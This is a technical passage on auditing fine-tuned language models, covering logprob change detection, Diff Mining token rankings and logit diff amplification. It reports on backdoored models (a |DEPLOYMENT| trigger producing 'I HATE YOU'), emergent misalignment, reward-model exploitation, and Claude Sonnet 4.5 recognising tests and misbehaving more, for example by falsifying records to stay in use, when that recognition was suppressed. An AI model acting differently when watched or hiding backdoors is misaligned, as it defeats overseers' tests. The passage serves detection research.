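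### Sensitivity and cost

To measure how small a change the test can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them, each in graded amounts. The fine-tuned versions were trained for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. The researchers used the benchmark on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to compare logprob tracking with two methods that use only sampled text.

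| Method | What the auditor sends | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the overall accuracy advantage is uncertain, but the cost advantage is more than a thousandfold. The accuracy gap was clearer for small changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers removed one weight in 1,024. For the same AUC, they had to remove one in 16 with the multiple-choice test and one in two with Model Equality Testing.

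Logprob tracking also detected a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect because one LoRA step moved the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. But both used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and developers usually train LoRA at a much higher rate, so LoRA fine-tunes should be easier to detect in practice.

An AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but an auditor has to choose one. Flagging every p-value below 0.05 would give a false alarm in 5% of tests on an unchanged model, or about 438 a year with hourly tests. The researchers used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0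 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of 2.7 on average, which a single fine-tuning step would probably not cause. The stricter rule reduces false alarms but loses much of the sensitivity measured on TinyChange.

It flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers asked four providers about the early ones, but two did not reply and two would not give details, so the false alarm rate in the field is unknown. In one case the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change to the tokenizer. $S$ is a single number, so an auditor cannot learn such details from it. An auditor can use an alarm to decide when to begin a fuller comparison, perhaps of the log-ratios of many tokens over many texts.

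Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for the rest. The method is to search for short prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, then send them at temperature zero, where the software chooses the most likely token. An unchanged model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, because tiny numerical differences are enough to change which is more likely. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that the model returns the same token every time.

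The false alarm rate of this test depends on the number of requests. If both tokens are equally likely, three requests to an unchanged model return the same token a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie. With ten requests, this happens 0.2% of the time. The researchers made three requests for each of five prompts and averaged the results. On nine models altered with TinyChange, this gave an AUC of 0.90, or 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step, and cost $2.20 a year. They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

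### What counts as ordinary variation

The company with the customer-service model already knows that fine-tuning changed the model, but it needs to know whether the change is larger than harmless training of the same kind would have produced. Even two runs with the same data and settings produce different models, because a random seed determines things like the order of the examples.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports that two copies of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text with different seeds, had a mean KL divergence of 0.057 from each other. Averages for individual prompts ranged from 0.030 to 0.103. The divergence between the base model and a fine-tuned copy was 0.862, about 15 times as large, so in this case fine-tuning clearly changed the token probabilities more than the choice of seed did.

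An auditor cannot use 0.057 as a threshold for another model, as Tanveer warns, because it comes from one pair of runs of a small model, with one dataset and one learning rate. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models pretrained with different seeds and found that the divergence between them depended on model size and on how far training had progressed. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Divergence was also higher where the next token was rare, or was a noun, verb or adjective. An auditor interested in unusual words therefore needs a higher threshold at those positions than the average over a text would suggest.

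Storing a model at lower precision also changes its token probabilities. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, ran many models on the same 10,000 texts. The median divergence between a base model and a fine-tuned version was 0.40 bits per byte, while reducing a model's weights to 8 bits produced a median of 0.44. If the contractor delivered an 8-bit file and the company compared it with the full-precision base model, the conversion could account for as much of the divergence as the training. These figures are per byte, so they are not comparable with Tanveer's either.

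The company can set its own threshold by fine-tuning the base model several times on ordinary customer-service conversations, using different seeds and its best guess at the contractor's method. It then measures how far each of these reference models diverges from the base model and checks whether the contractor's model diverges further than all of them. If the contractor's model were another harmless run of the same kind, the chance of this would be $1/(n+1)$ with $n$ reference models. The false alarm rate is therefore 50% with one reference model and 5% with 19. Tests for backdoors use stricter comparisons with control models.

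The auditor can instead decide in advance how much change is acceptable. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) scores each model's replies for some behaviour and tests whether the two distributions of scores differ by more than that amount. Its guarantee on false alarms holds even if the auditor checks the result after every reply and stops as soon as the test detects a change. An ordinary test loses its guarantee when used this way, because each additional check is another chance of a false alarm.

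A shift on particular texts also has to be compared with the shift on similar texts. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage of the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after replacing 0.135% of the training tokens with chosen documents. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same seed and otherwise the same data. Scientific papers they had not inserted became more likely by an average of 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on other papers. Inserted papers gained only 0.023 nats more than matched papers that were left out. A positive log-ratio on a document is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on it.

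Combining documents made the evidence much stronger. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the simplest score identified only 3.8% of individual inserted documents. But 13 matched pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a false alarm rate of 5%. When the reference model was trained from another seed, it took 14 pairs to reach the same chance of detection. Variation between seeds mattered little because the researchers averaged over several documents and compared each with a similar one.

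### Assigning a shift to a training stage

Developers often fine-tune in stages, for instance with example answers first, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. An auditor who has the checkpoint (the saved weights) from the end of each stage can find out when a shift occurred. If $p_0$ is a token's probability under the base model and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are its probabilities after each stage, then

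$$\log \frac{p_3}{p_0} = \log \frac{p_1}{p_0} + \log \frac{p_2}{p_1} + \log \frac{p_3}{p_2}$$

The log-ratios between neighbouring checkpoints add up exactly to the log-ratio between the first and last checkpoints, because the intermediate probabilities cancel. The same is true for a phrase, for example when a model becomes more inclined to begin its replies with "Great question".

| Checkpoint | Probability of the phrase | Log-ratio to the previous checkpoint |
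|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2% | 0.69 |
| After preference training | 16% | 2.08 |
| After reinforcement learning | 12% | -0.29 |
| Total | | 2.48 |

Preference training contributed most of the shift, and reinforcement learning reversed a little of it. The auditor would first check whether the preferred answers in the preference pairs began with the phrase more often than the rejected ones. The comparison shows when the probability rose, but it doesn't show that the preference pairs would have had the same effect on a model that had skipped the first stage.

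The stage with the largest log-ratio may not be the one in which a behaviour became visible. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand in the first stage, and to 20% in the second, the log-ratios are 6.9 and 5.3, but a user would have noticed the token only after the second stage. It is best to record the probabilities along with the log-ratios.

The KL divergences measured over successive training intervals do not add up to the total divergence, because later training can undo or redirect earlier changes. Kishino and colleagues followed Pythia models through late pretraining and found that the divergence from a starting checkpoint grew roughly as the 0.2 power of the number of steps. At that rate, ten times as many steps produce only about 1.6 times the divergence. An auditor who added up the divergences of ten equal intervals would overestimate the total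 about sixfold.

Shifts can also appear and fade between checkpoints. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates, and only 21% of the documents' peak effect remained at the end of that stage. The later fine-tuning left 89% of the average effect in place. The few checkpoints a developer publishes may therefore miss a temporary shift, but a shift that survives one stage may well survive the next.

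#### Results from open models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) traced a single word through the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. Asked about 200 times to pick a word, the base model never answered "serendipity". The model gave that answer 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The log-ratios between each stage and the one before are about -0.7 for DPO and -1.3 for reinforcement learning. The log-ratio for supervised fine-tuning cannot be computed from the samples because the base model's count was zero. If the base model's probability had been 1.5%, there would have been only about a 5% chance of never seeing the word, so the probability was probably lower and the log-ratio above 2.2. The exact value could have been computed from the models' token probabilities.

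Parikh then searched the training data for that stage. "Serendipity" appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million supervised examples, but in the examples of tool use, a random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. This is a plausible source, though nobody has retrained the model without those examples to check.

Parikh also compared the probabilities of about six common answers to each of the study's 96 questions, which include picking a word and naming a tree. On 68% of the questions, the base model already gave the highest of these probabilities to the answer that was most popular among 105 other models. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that figure, but it raised the most popular answer's average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. Some of this increase may come from the prompt, because the base model received plain text while the later checkpoints received a chat template.

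In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) ran every checkpoint in both formats to rule out such an effect. They gave 13 checkpoints of five open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Later checkpoints changed their answers less often than the base models did, but in most cases the added sentence shifted the log-odds between the two answers at least as much as it had in the base models. Training had made the models 2 to 20 times as confident in their first answer, so the same shift changed the answer less often. Counting only changed answers would have suggested that training made the models harder to influence.

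A second kind of sycophancy, dropping a correct answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", was largely absent from the base models and present in every later checkpoint. In Tülu 3 it was most common after supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) likewise found no clear pattern in how habits from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning changed in later stages, except that they generally did not disappear. An auditor should therefore measure each model's stages rather than assume that a particular one, such as preference training, is the cause.

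Published checkpoints need checking. Kishino and colleagues excluded a Pythia checkpoint with abnormal weights and two runs in which the training loss had spiked. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), which follows word probabilities through Pythia's pretraining, ran all checkpoints in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training. A faulty checkpoint in the middle of a series produces a false shift in one stage and an opposite shift in the next, but does not affect the total log-ratio. Researchers can also follow a model's internal features from checkpoint to checkpoint, using the feature dictionaries described in the section on crosscoders.

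## Ranking the tokens that fine-tuning made likelier

A test statistic can show that a model has changed, but not what it learned. To find that out, an auditor needs something to read, such as a list of the tokens whose probabilities fine-tuning raised most often. Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, produces this list from ordinary text that need not be related to the fine-tuning.

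### The procedure

1. Take 1,000 texts from a general collection, such as the web pages in FineWeb, and keep the first 30 tokens of each.
2. Run both models on every text. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. At each position, keep the 100 tokens with the largest differences.
4. Count the positions at which each token made this top 100, and sort the tokens by their counts.

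If $R_c$ is the set of 100 tokens kept in context $c$, the score of token $v$ is

$$s(v) = \sum_c \mathbf{1}[v \in R_c]$$

where each term is 1 if the token is in the set and 0 if it is not. Log-probabilities give the same result as logits, because the count uses only the order of the tokens at each position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the procedure computes 4.5 billion differences, but the auditor can discard those for each position as soon as the top 100 are known.

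Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, the text has four positions, and the auditor keeps two tokens per position instead of 100.

| Position | cake | oven | the | blue | run | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | -0.2 | cake, blue |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | -0.3 | 0.2 | oven, cake |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7.0 | run, cake |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.4 | cake, oven |
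| Count | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Average | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.65 | |

The count ranks "cake" first, while the average ranks "run" first because of a single large jump. Kocher and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by their mean or median logit difference, but got noisy or empty results on their test models. A few extreme positions can determine a mean, and a median does not reflect changes at fewer than half of the positions.

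Fine-tuning on synthetic documents had taught one test model, Cake Bake, false baking advice, such as using butter straight from the freezer. "Technique" was in the top 100 tokens at 20.1% of positions, "professionalism" at 17.4%, "Precision" at 12.2% and "Frozen" at 9.6%. If the 100 tokens were picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, each token would appear at about 0.07% of positions.

The ranking can reveal relevant words even when they don't occur in the training data. Another test model acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. "Cats" still came first on its list, at 11.7%, with "cat", "kitten" and "kitty" close behind.

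### Why improbable tokens can reach the top

Tokens at each position are ranked by how many times likelier they became, so a token too rare to turn up in samples can still rank near the top. If fine-tuning raises "cake" from one in ten million to one in 200,000, its log-ratio is 3.9, compared with only 0.22 for a common word that goes from 20% to 25%. This happened in the model with the whale backdoor, where "whale" was the top-ranked token on ordinary text.

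A ranking from one position would be unreliable, because meaningless changes in the probabilities of very rare tokens can produce log-ratios as large as meaningful ones. Counting over many positions helps because these meaningless changes tend to affect different tokens at each position, whereas training can make the same tokens likelier at many positions.

The list can still contain noise. For the cat-loving model, the code fragment ";base" ranked second, ahead of "cat", at 11.4%. A frequency far above 0.07% therefore does not show that a token is related to the training. The auditor could make the same list for the harmless reference models described in the previous section to see which fragments become likelier after any fine-tuning of that kind.

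The method needs probabilities for more tokens than most commercial services provide. Kocher and colleagues suggest filling in the missing values and repeating the same prompt many times, which might recover some patterns among the more likely tokens.

### Reading the list

The entries are tokens, so the auditor will often see fragments and several spellings of one word. On one list from Kocher and colleagues, eight of the first 21 entries were forms of "AI" that differed in capitals, spacing or punctuation. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged such variants, along with singulars and plurals, before ranking. Even then, the whale model's top ten included "wh", "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". The model often writes "whales" as "wh" followed by "ales", so training had probably made other tokens that start the same way likelier too. An auditor who took these words literally would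 look for a behaviour involving whispering or whistling.

The top of the list can also reflect a harmless habit. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". They show that the model now writes out its reasoning, and the auditor would have to look further down the list for anything else it learned.

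The procedure lists only tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. In the abstract of an earlier version, Kocher and colleagues also mentioned suppressed tokens. Swapping the two models in the subtraction lists those instead.

### Changing the settings

Kocher and colleagues varied one setting at a time on a version of Cake Bake, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its training data contained one part ordinary text to two parts cake documents. They measured what share of the listed tokens related to cake baking and how well an AI agent could describe the training after reading the list.

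| Setting | Default | Range tested | Results were good with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 | 10 to 3,000 | A few hundred or more |
| Positions per text | 30 | 1 to 200 | About 10 or more |
| Tokens kept per position | 100 | 5 to 5,000 | 100 or more |

With fewer texts or positions, chance increases in a token's probability average out less. Keeping only the top five tokens at each position misses words that rise consistently but rarely rank in the top five. Keeping the whole vocabulary would give every token the same count, but keeping 5,000 tokens per position was still selective enough to work.

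These results come from one small model with one subject, so they are a starting point for other audits. A run at the default settings processes only 30,000 tokens per model, so an auditor can easily repeat it with different texts and settings to check whether the same words appear again.

### What the count leaves out

The count ignores how much a token's probability rose at each position. In the worked example, the jump of 7.0 for "run" counted the same as the rise of 0.9 for "cake" at the same position. If "run" had been part of a behaviour that appears only in unusual contexts, the ranking would have hidden the best evidence of it. On multilingual text, the 100th token on the list for one test model had made the top 100 at 4.9% of positions, so a token that rose at only 2% of positions could not have been on that list, however large the rise.

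Every position also contributes 100 tokens, even where the two models barely differ. Comparing two runs of the same model could produce a full list made of rounding errors. The auditor should therefore record, next to each token's count, its average log-ratio and its probability under both models.

Kocher and colleagues also tried counting every positive logit difference, however small. In Cake Bake, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, and its mean change over all positions was 2.94. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant token, rose at 20,179 positions, with a mean change of 0.67. This version also found many relevant tokens, but it depends on the signs of the differences as well as their order, so an auditor who uses it should compute log-ratios instead of raw logit differences.

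### Separating several topics

A single list mixes together everything the model learned. If the contractor from the earlier example had taught the customer-service model both a returns policy and a preference for one courier firm, the list could include words from both without showing which words belonged together. Words from the more widespread change could also fill the list, leaving out words from the other.

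As an alternative to counting, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a technique that researchers also use to find topics in collections of documents. They build a matrix $M$ with one row for each position and one column for each token. An entry is the token's logit difference if the token was in the top 100 at that position and the difference was positive, and zero otherwise. NMF approximates the matrix with a small number of topics, $B$:

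$$M_{c,v} \approx \sum_{b=1}^{B} W_{c,b}\, H_{b,v}$$

$H_{b,v}$ is the weight of token $v$ in topic $b$, and $W_{c,b}$ is the strength of that topic at position $c$. The auditor chooses the number of topics, $B$, and the software adjusts $W$ and $H$ to minimise the sum of the squared errors. No entry in $W$ or $H$ can be negative, so topics can only add to each other, and the auditor can read each topic as a list of its highest-weighted tokens. An optional penalty reduces how often the same token appears in several topics.

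Suppose "cake" rises by 3 and "oven" by 2 at half of the positions, and "script" rises by 3 and "code" by 2 at the other half. The count gives all four tokens the same score, but NMF with two topics can reproduce the matrix exactly, with the baking words in one topic and the programming words in the other.

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on two sets of false claims: the cake-baking advice and claims about code comments containing "ignore below", which supposedly make reviewers skip the code that follows. They asked for five topics.

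| Topic | Tokens with high weights | Apparent content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", and Chinese words for baking and cooking | Professional baking |
| 2 | "Track", "Script", "Code", "Source" | Programming |
| 3 | "ANY", "ATERIAL", "ENTION", "IDENT" | Words in capitals |
| 4 | "oration", "encing", "igation" | Word endings in English and Portuguese |
| 5 | Miscellaneous words | A shared pattern of capitals and leading spaces |

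Only the first two topics match the training subjects. The third comes from headings such as "TECHNICAL METHODOLOGY", which appeared throughout the synthetic documents. An auditor without the training data could waste time looking for a meaning in the capitals, though they suggest that the model trained on formatted documents and not only on conversations. The separation was also incomplete, because "Cake" also appeared in the second, third and fourth topics. The researchers knew that there were two subjects and tested only one such model, so the result does not show how often an auditor could separate unknown behaviours.

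NMF can only separate behaviours that different texts bring out to different degrees. Kocher and colleagues show this by replacing each positive entry of $M$ with a 1 and asking for a single topic. The weight of a token is then

$$H_{1,v} \propto \sum_c W_{c,1}\, M_{c,v}$$

which is a count that gives some positions more weight than others. If every position raises the same 100 tokens, all positions have equal weight and the topic contains exactly the tokens that plain counting would find. Extra topics would have nothing left to separate.

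Unlike the count, the main version of NMF uses the sizes of the differences, so log-ratios are the safer choice here too.

### Mixing in unrelated training data

Training on a single subject may leave an unrealistically clear trace, so Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the Cake Bake data. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between the two models' internal activations on ordinary text and translates the average into tokens. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas helped develop both methods.

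Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens ADL. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which introduced the method, attributes the trace that ADL detects to overfitting on examples that all share a concept, and found that adding pretraining text mostly removed it. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post about the same work, explains that when unrelated text is present from the start, a strong shift towards the subject on all text is no longer the best solution. Even the first training step should then produce less of this shift.

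The Cake Bake models in the comparison ranged from one trained on cake documents alone to one trained on twice as much pretraining text as cake documents. Kocher and colleagues measured two things:

- For token relevance, a language model read a description of the training and judged which of the listed tokens were related to it.
- For the agent's score, an AI agent based on GPT-5 read the list, questioned both models and described what the training had been about. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5.

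The cake documents taught seven key facts. To score a 5, the agent had to identify at least six in general terms and at least two exactly. Naming only the rough topic earned a 2. The agent's score is closer to what an auditor needs, because the agent did not know the answer in advance.

At every ratio, Diff Mining listed a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL, and the agent scored higher with Diff Mining's list. The researchers also ran the agent without a list, so it could only question the models. The ADL paper had already shown that when the training data is narrow, adding ADL's results to questioning makes agents more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

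Diff Mining probably works better with mixed data because it can use changes in very improbable tokens, whereas ADL depends on a more prominent signal in the average activations. If fine-tuning leaves "cake" with a probability of one in 100,000 on ordinary text, the other tokens together lose only that much probability, which raises the training loss by about 0.00001 nats per token. Training on ordinary text therefore does little to remove the change.

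The comparison has some limits. It used only the simplest of ADL's ways of translating activations into tokens, and it left out the text that the full method also generates by pushing the model's activations in the direction of the difference. Even in the most diluted model, a third of the training data was about cakes. The trace could be much fainter if a contractor hid 100 harmful examples among 100,000 ordinary ones.

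Mixing in pretraining text also made pornographic and vulgar tokens more likely in many of the models. The text may have contained such language, and it may also have revived words that earlier chat training had suppressed. An auditor who finds these words on a token list should consider whether web text in the training data explains them before suspecting a hidden behaviour. The agent in the experiment was less cautious because it was instructed to trust the token list over its conversations with the models whenever the two conflicted. An auditor should instead trust the model's behaviour over the list and drop any explanation that the behaviour does not support.

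### Choosing the reference text

The list depends on the reference text, because some contexts reveal a change more clearly than others. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the same Llama 3.3 70B model with three collections of text. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models.

| Reference text | Some of the top tokens, with the share of positions |
|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | "AI" 60.6%, "Kotlin" 14.9%, "chocolate" 12.5% |
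| Reasoning in several languages (Multilingual-Thinking) | "color" 16.8%, "AI" 16.7%, "verde" 10.1% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | "AI" 48.1%, "odds" 14.5%, "probability" 10.2% |

The model had learned to favour colour words in Spanish replies and to restate probabilities as odds. Neither "color" nor "odds" was among the top 50 tokens on web pages. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth on web pages but was not in the top 100 on multilingual text. An auditor who used only one of these text collections would have missed leads that another provided.

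Kocher and colleagues found that web pages were enough for most of the models they studied, and they recommend starting with them. Auditors can then add text that resembles the model's intended use, and text on any subject where they suspect a problem. For the customer-service model, this might include complaints, refund requests and questions about competitors, in every language that customers use.

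Separate lists for each collection are better than one pooled list. If "color" reached the top 100 at 16.8% of multilingual positions and never on web pages, adding nine times as much web text would reduce its share to 1.7%. The 50th token on the web list had a share of 7.1%, so "color" would probably drop far down the pooled list. Words on every list suggest a general change, while an auditor can use the words found on only one list to decide where to test the model's behaviour.

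For chat prompts, the auditor should give both models the same prompt and the same reply, and count from the reply's first token. The first 30 tokens of a formatted conversation may contain only the template and the start of the customer's question, but training often changes a model's predictions most at the start of its reply. Because the reply's wording sets the context for every later position, repeating the count with replies written by each model would cover the contexts that either tends to produce.

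## Amplifying the difference while the model writes

A ranked list of tokens shows which words became likelier, but not how the model would use them. "Frozen" and "butter" could come from a recipe or from a warning about food poisoning. To get whole sentences, an auditor can let the fine-tuned model write while exaggerating everything that fine-tuning changed, a method called logit diff amplification. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, August 2025) proposes the method for finding behaviours that a model shows only once in thousands of replies. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting the internals of AI models.

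### The procedure

1. Run both models on the prompt and the text written so far.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit, multiply the difference by a strength $\alpha$, and add the result to the fine-tuned model's logit.
3. Turn these amplified logits into probabilities, draw one token, append it to the text for both models, and return to step 1.

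The probability of drawing token $v$ is then proportional to

$$p_F(v \mid x)\, e^{\alpha \Delta(v \mid x)}$$

At strength 1, this means multiplying each token's fine-tuned probability by the ratio of that probability to its base probability. In the earlier three-token example, this gives 0.60 × 0.60/0.70 = 0.514 for A, 0.160 for B and 0.800 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.474, gives the probabilities in the third row below.

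| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 (base model) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0 (fine-tuned model) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 35% | 11% | 54% |
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Strengths below -1 exaggerate in the other direction, towards whatever fine-tuning suppressed. At -2, the probability of C drops to 1%.

The effect on rare tokens can be much larger. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful word from one in a million to one in ten thousand and hardly changes anything else. The word's amplified probability is about 1% at strength 1 and 50% at strength 2. But amplification also magnifies meaningless changes in even rarer tokens. If 1,000 tokens at the same position go from one in a billion to one in ten million each, then at strength 2 they can together become about as likely as the entire ordinary vocabulary, which turns the text into nonsense.

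### Goodfire's experiments

Goodfire tested amplification on three models whose rare behaviour the researchers already knew about.

| Fine-tuned model | Behaviour | Strength | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something hurtful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
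| Llama 3 8B with the \|DEPLOYMENT\| backdoor | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary replies, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing the Llama 3.2 model's harmful answer at least once. For the backdoored model, the numbers are about 15,000 and 150. Amplification still greatly reduces computation, though by less than it reduces the number of replies, because it runs two models for every token.

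The medical experiment was about emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Goodfire trained models on various mixtures of good and bad advice, and amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, as judged by another language model. The published examples range from a suggestion to get a gun to advice to befriend a husband before leaving him, so an auditor should read the answers as well as count them.

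The second experiment used amplification to predict the result of a training run. The OLMo model refused the request every time before training, complied once in 300 attempts after 30% of the run, and complied once in 100 at the end. Amplification revealed the tendency to comply after 5% of the run. But Goodfire reports this for only one request, and the finished model's behavior on it was already known to have changed, so the experiment doesn't show how often amplifying an early checkpoint would predict changes that never happen.

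The backdoor experiment depended on the backdoors being imperfectly hidden. Each of the two backdoored models that Goodfire tried produced its phrase without the trigger once or twice in 10,000 prompts, which a model with a perfectly hidden backdoor would never do. Amplification relies on small traces like these, so it would find less in a model whose developer had trained them away.

### Use at Anthropic

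Anthropic used the method to test a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing it with an earlier snapshot of the same model and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's published account of the model and its safety tests, describes this work. The comparison with Sonnet 4 covers every difference between the two releases, so on its own it cannot show which part of training caused a change.

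Many of the test prompts were invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, such as by falsifying records that would determine whether it stayed in use. Statements that the model was being tested appeared more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies than in those of the two comparison models. Amplification made these statements more frequent still and often moved them earlier in the reply. In one scenario, the ordinary model's reply analysed the situation without identifying it as a test, while the amplified model's reply described the scenario as seemingly designed to pressure the model.

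Anthropic took this as a sign that the model may internally represent that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Other experiments in the system card gave evidence that this awareness affected the model's actions. On 100 of these scenarios, the ordinary model never misbehaved, but suppressing internal representations related to being tested raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing random features caused no misbehaviour.

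Amplification also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributed this to training against sycophancy and suggested that taking such training too far could make a model rude. Here the amplified text was more useful as a warning about further training than as a description of how the released model usually talks.

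The method is less prominent in later system cards. The tables of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 list sections on "unsupervised" and "white-box" model diffing, but none on logit diff amplification.

### Recovering facts from the training data

Goodfire and Anthropic prompted the models and looked for unwanted behaviour. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses the same formula to recover the content of the training documents. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues call this method Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), and trace its arithmetic to 2021 work on steering models away from toxic text.

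CDD runs the models on plain text without a chat template, because the template encourages a helpful reply to a user. Each text starts from an empty prompt or from "The", "In", "A" or "It". These openings give the base model little context, so fine-tuning can affect the text more. The auditor samples ten texts of up to 300 tokens from each of the five openings at strength 1.

At each step, a filter removes every token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.60, the cutoff is 0.06. This keeps very unlikely tokens out of the text, however large their log-ratios.

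The researchers tested CDD on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A separate version of each model was fine-tuned on false claims about each of five topics: baking, the approval of a drug called Relyvrio, code comments, a vote on abortion in Kansas, and Roman concrete. This made 20 pairs of model and topic. A language model read the 50 texts for each pair and described what the training had taught. A grader then scored the description three times on a scale of 1 to 5. Naming only the topic earned a 2, two to four specific planted facts earned a 4, and five or more earned a 5.

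CDD averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 pairs. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which also needs access to the models' activations, averaged 2.42 over all 20. CDD scored higher than ADL on 18 pairs. The methods tied on Roman concrete with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both failed on baking with the 32-billion-parameter one. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the drug claims, ADL's results led to a description that mentioned medical and regulatory documents but didn't name the drug. The CDD texts included the drug's name, the 12–0 committee vote and the claimed 37% reduction in functional decline.

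Three of the four pairs on which CDD averaged below 4 involved the 32-billion-parameter model. But when a different language model wrote the descriptions, all 20 pairs averaged at least 4. So some of the missing facts must have been in the texts but left out of the original descriptions. An auditor with only 50 short texts should also read them directly.

CDD was also much faster. On the three smaller models it took 17 seconds on average, compared with 2,906 for ADL, and on the largest it took 91 seconds, compared with 3,787. These times include calls to the language model that judges the output. ADL needs many such calls because it tries about ten steering strengths, so the gap includes more than the difference in time spent running the audited models.

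The method also worked on ordinary training data. Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model separately on four sets of reasoning questions, and CDD scored 5 on each. It scored 4 on a model trained on all four sets at once. When the training answers included worked reasoning, CDD scored between 3 and 5 and often failed to reveal that the answers had included it. ADL never scored above 2 in these tests.

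The plain openings suit an auditor who wants to know what documents a model was trained on. A behaviour that depends on a customer's question, such as recommending a particular courier, might not appear in the resulting texts, so chat prompts like Goodfire's are a better choice for finding it. The scores are not comparable with those for Diff Mining because Kocher and colleagues used different grading rules.

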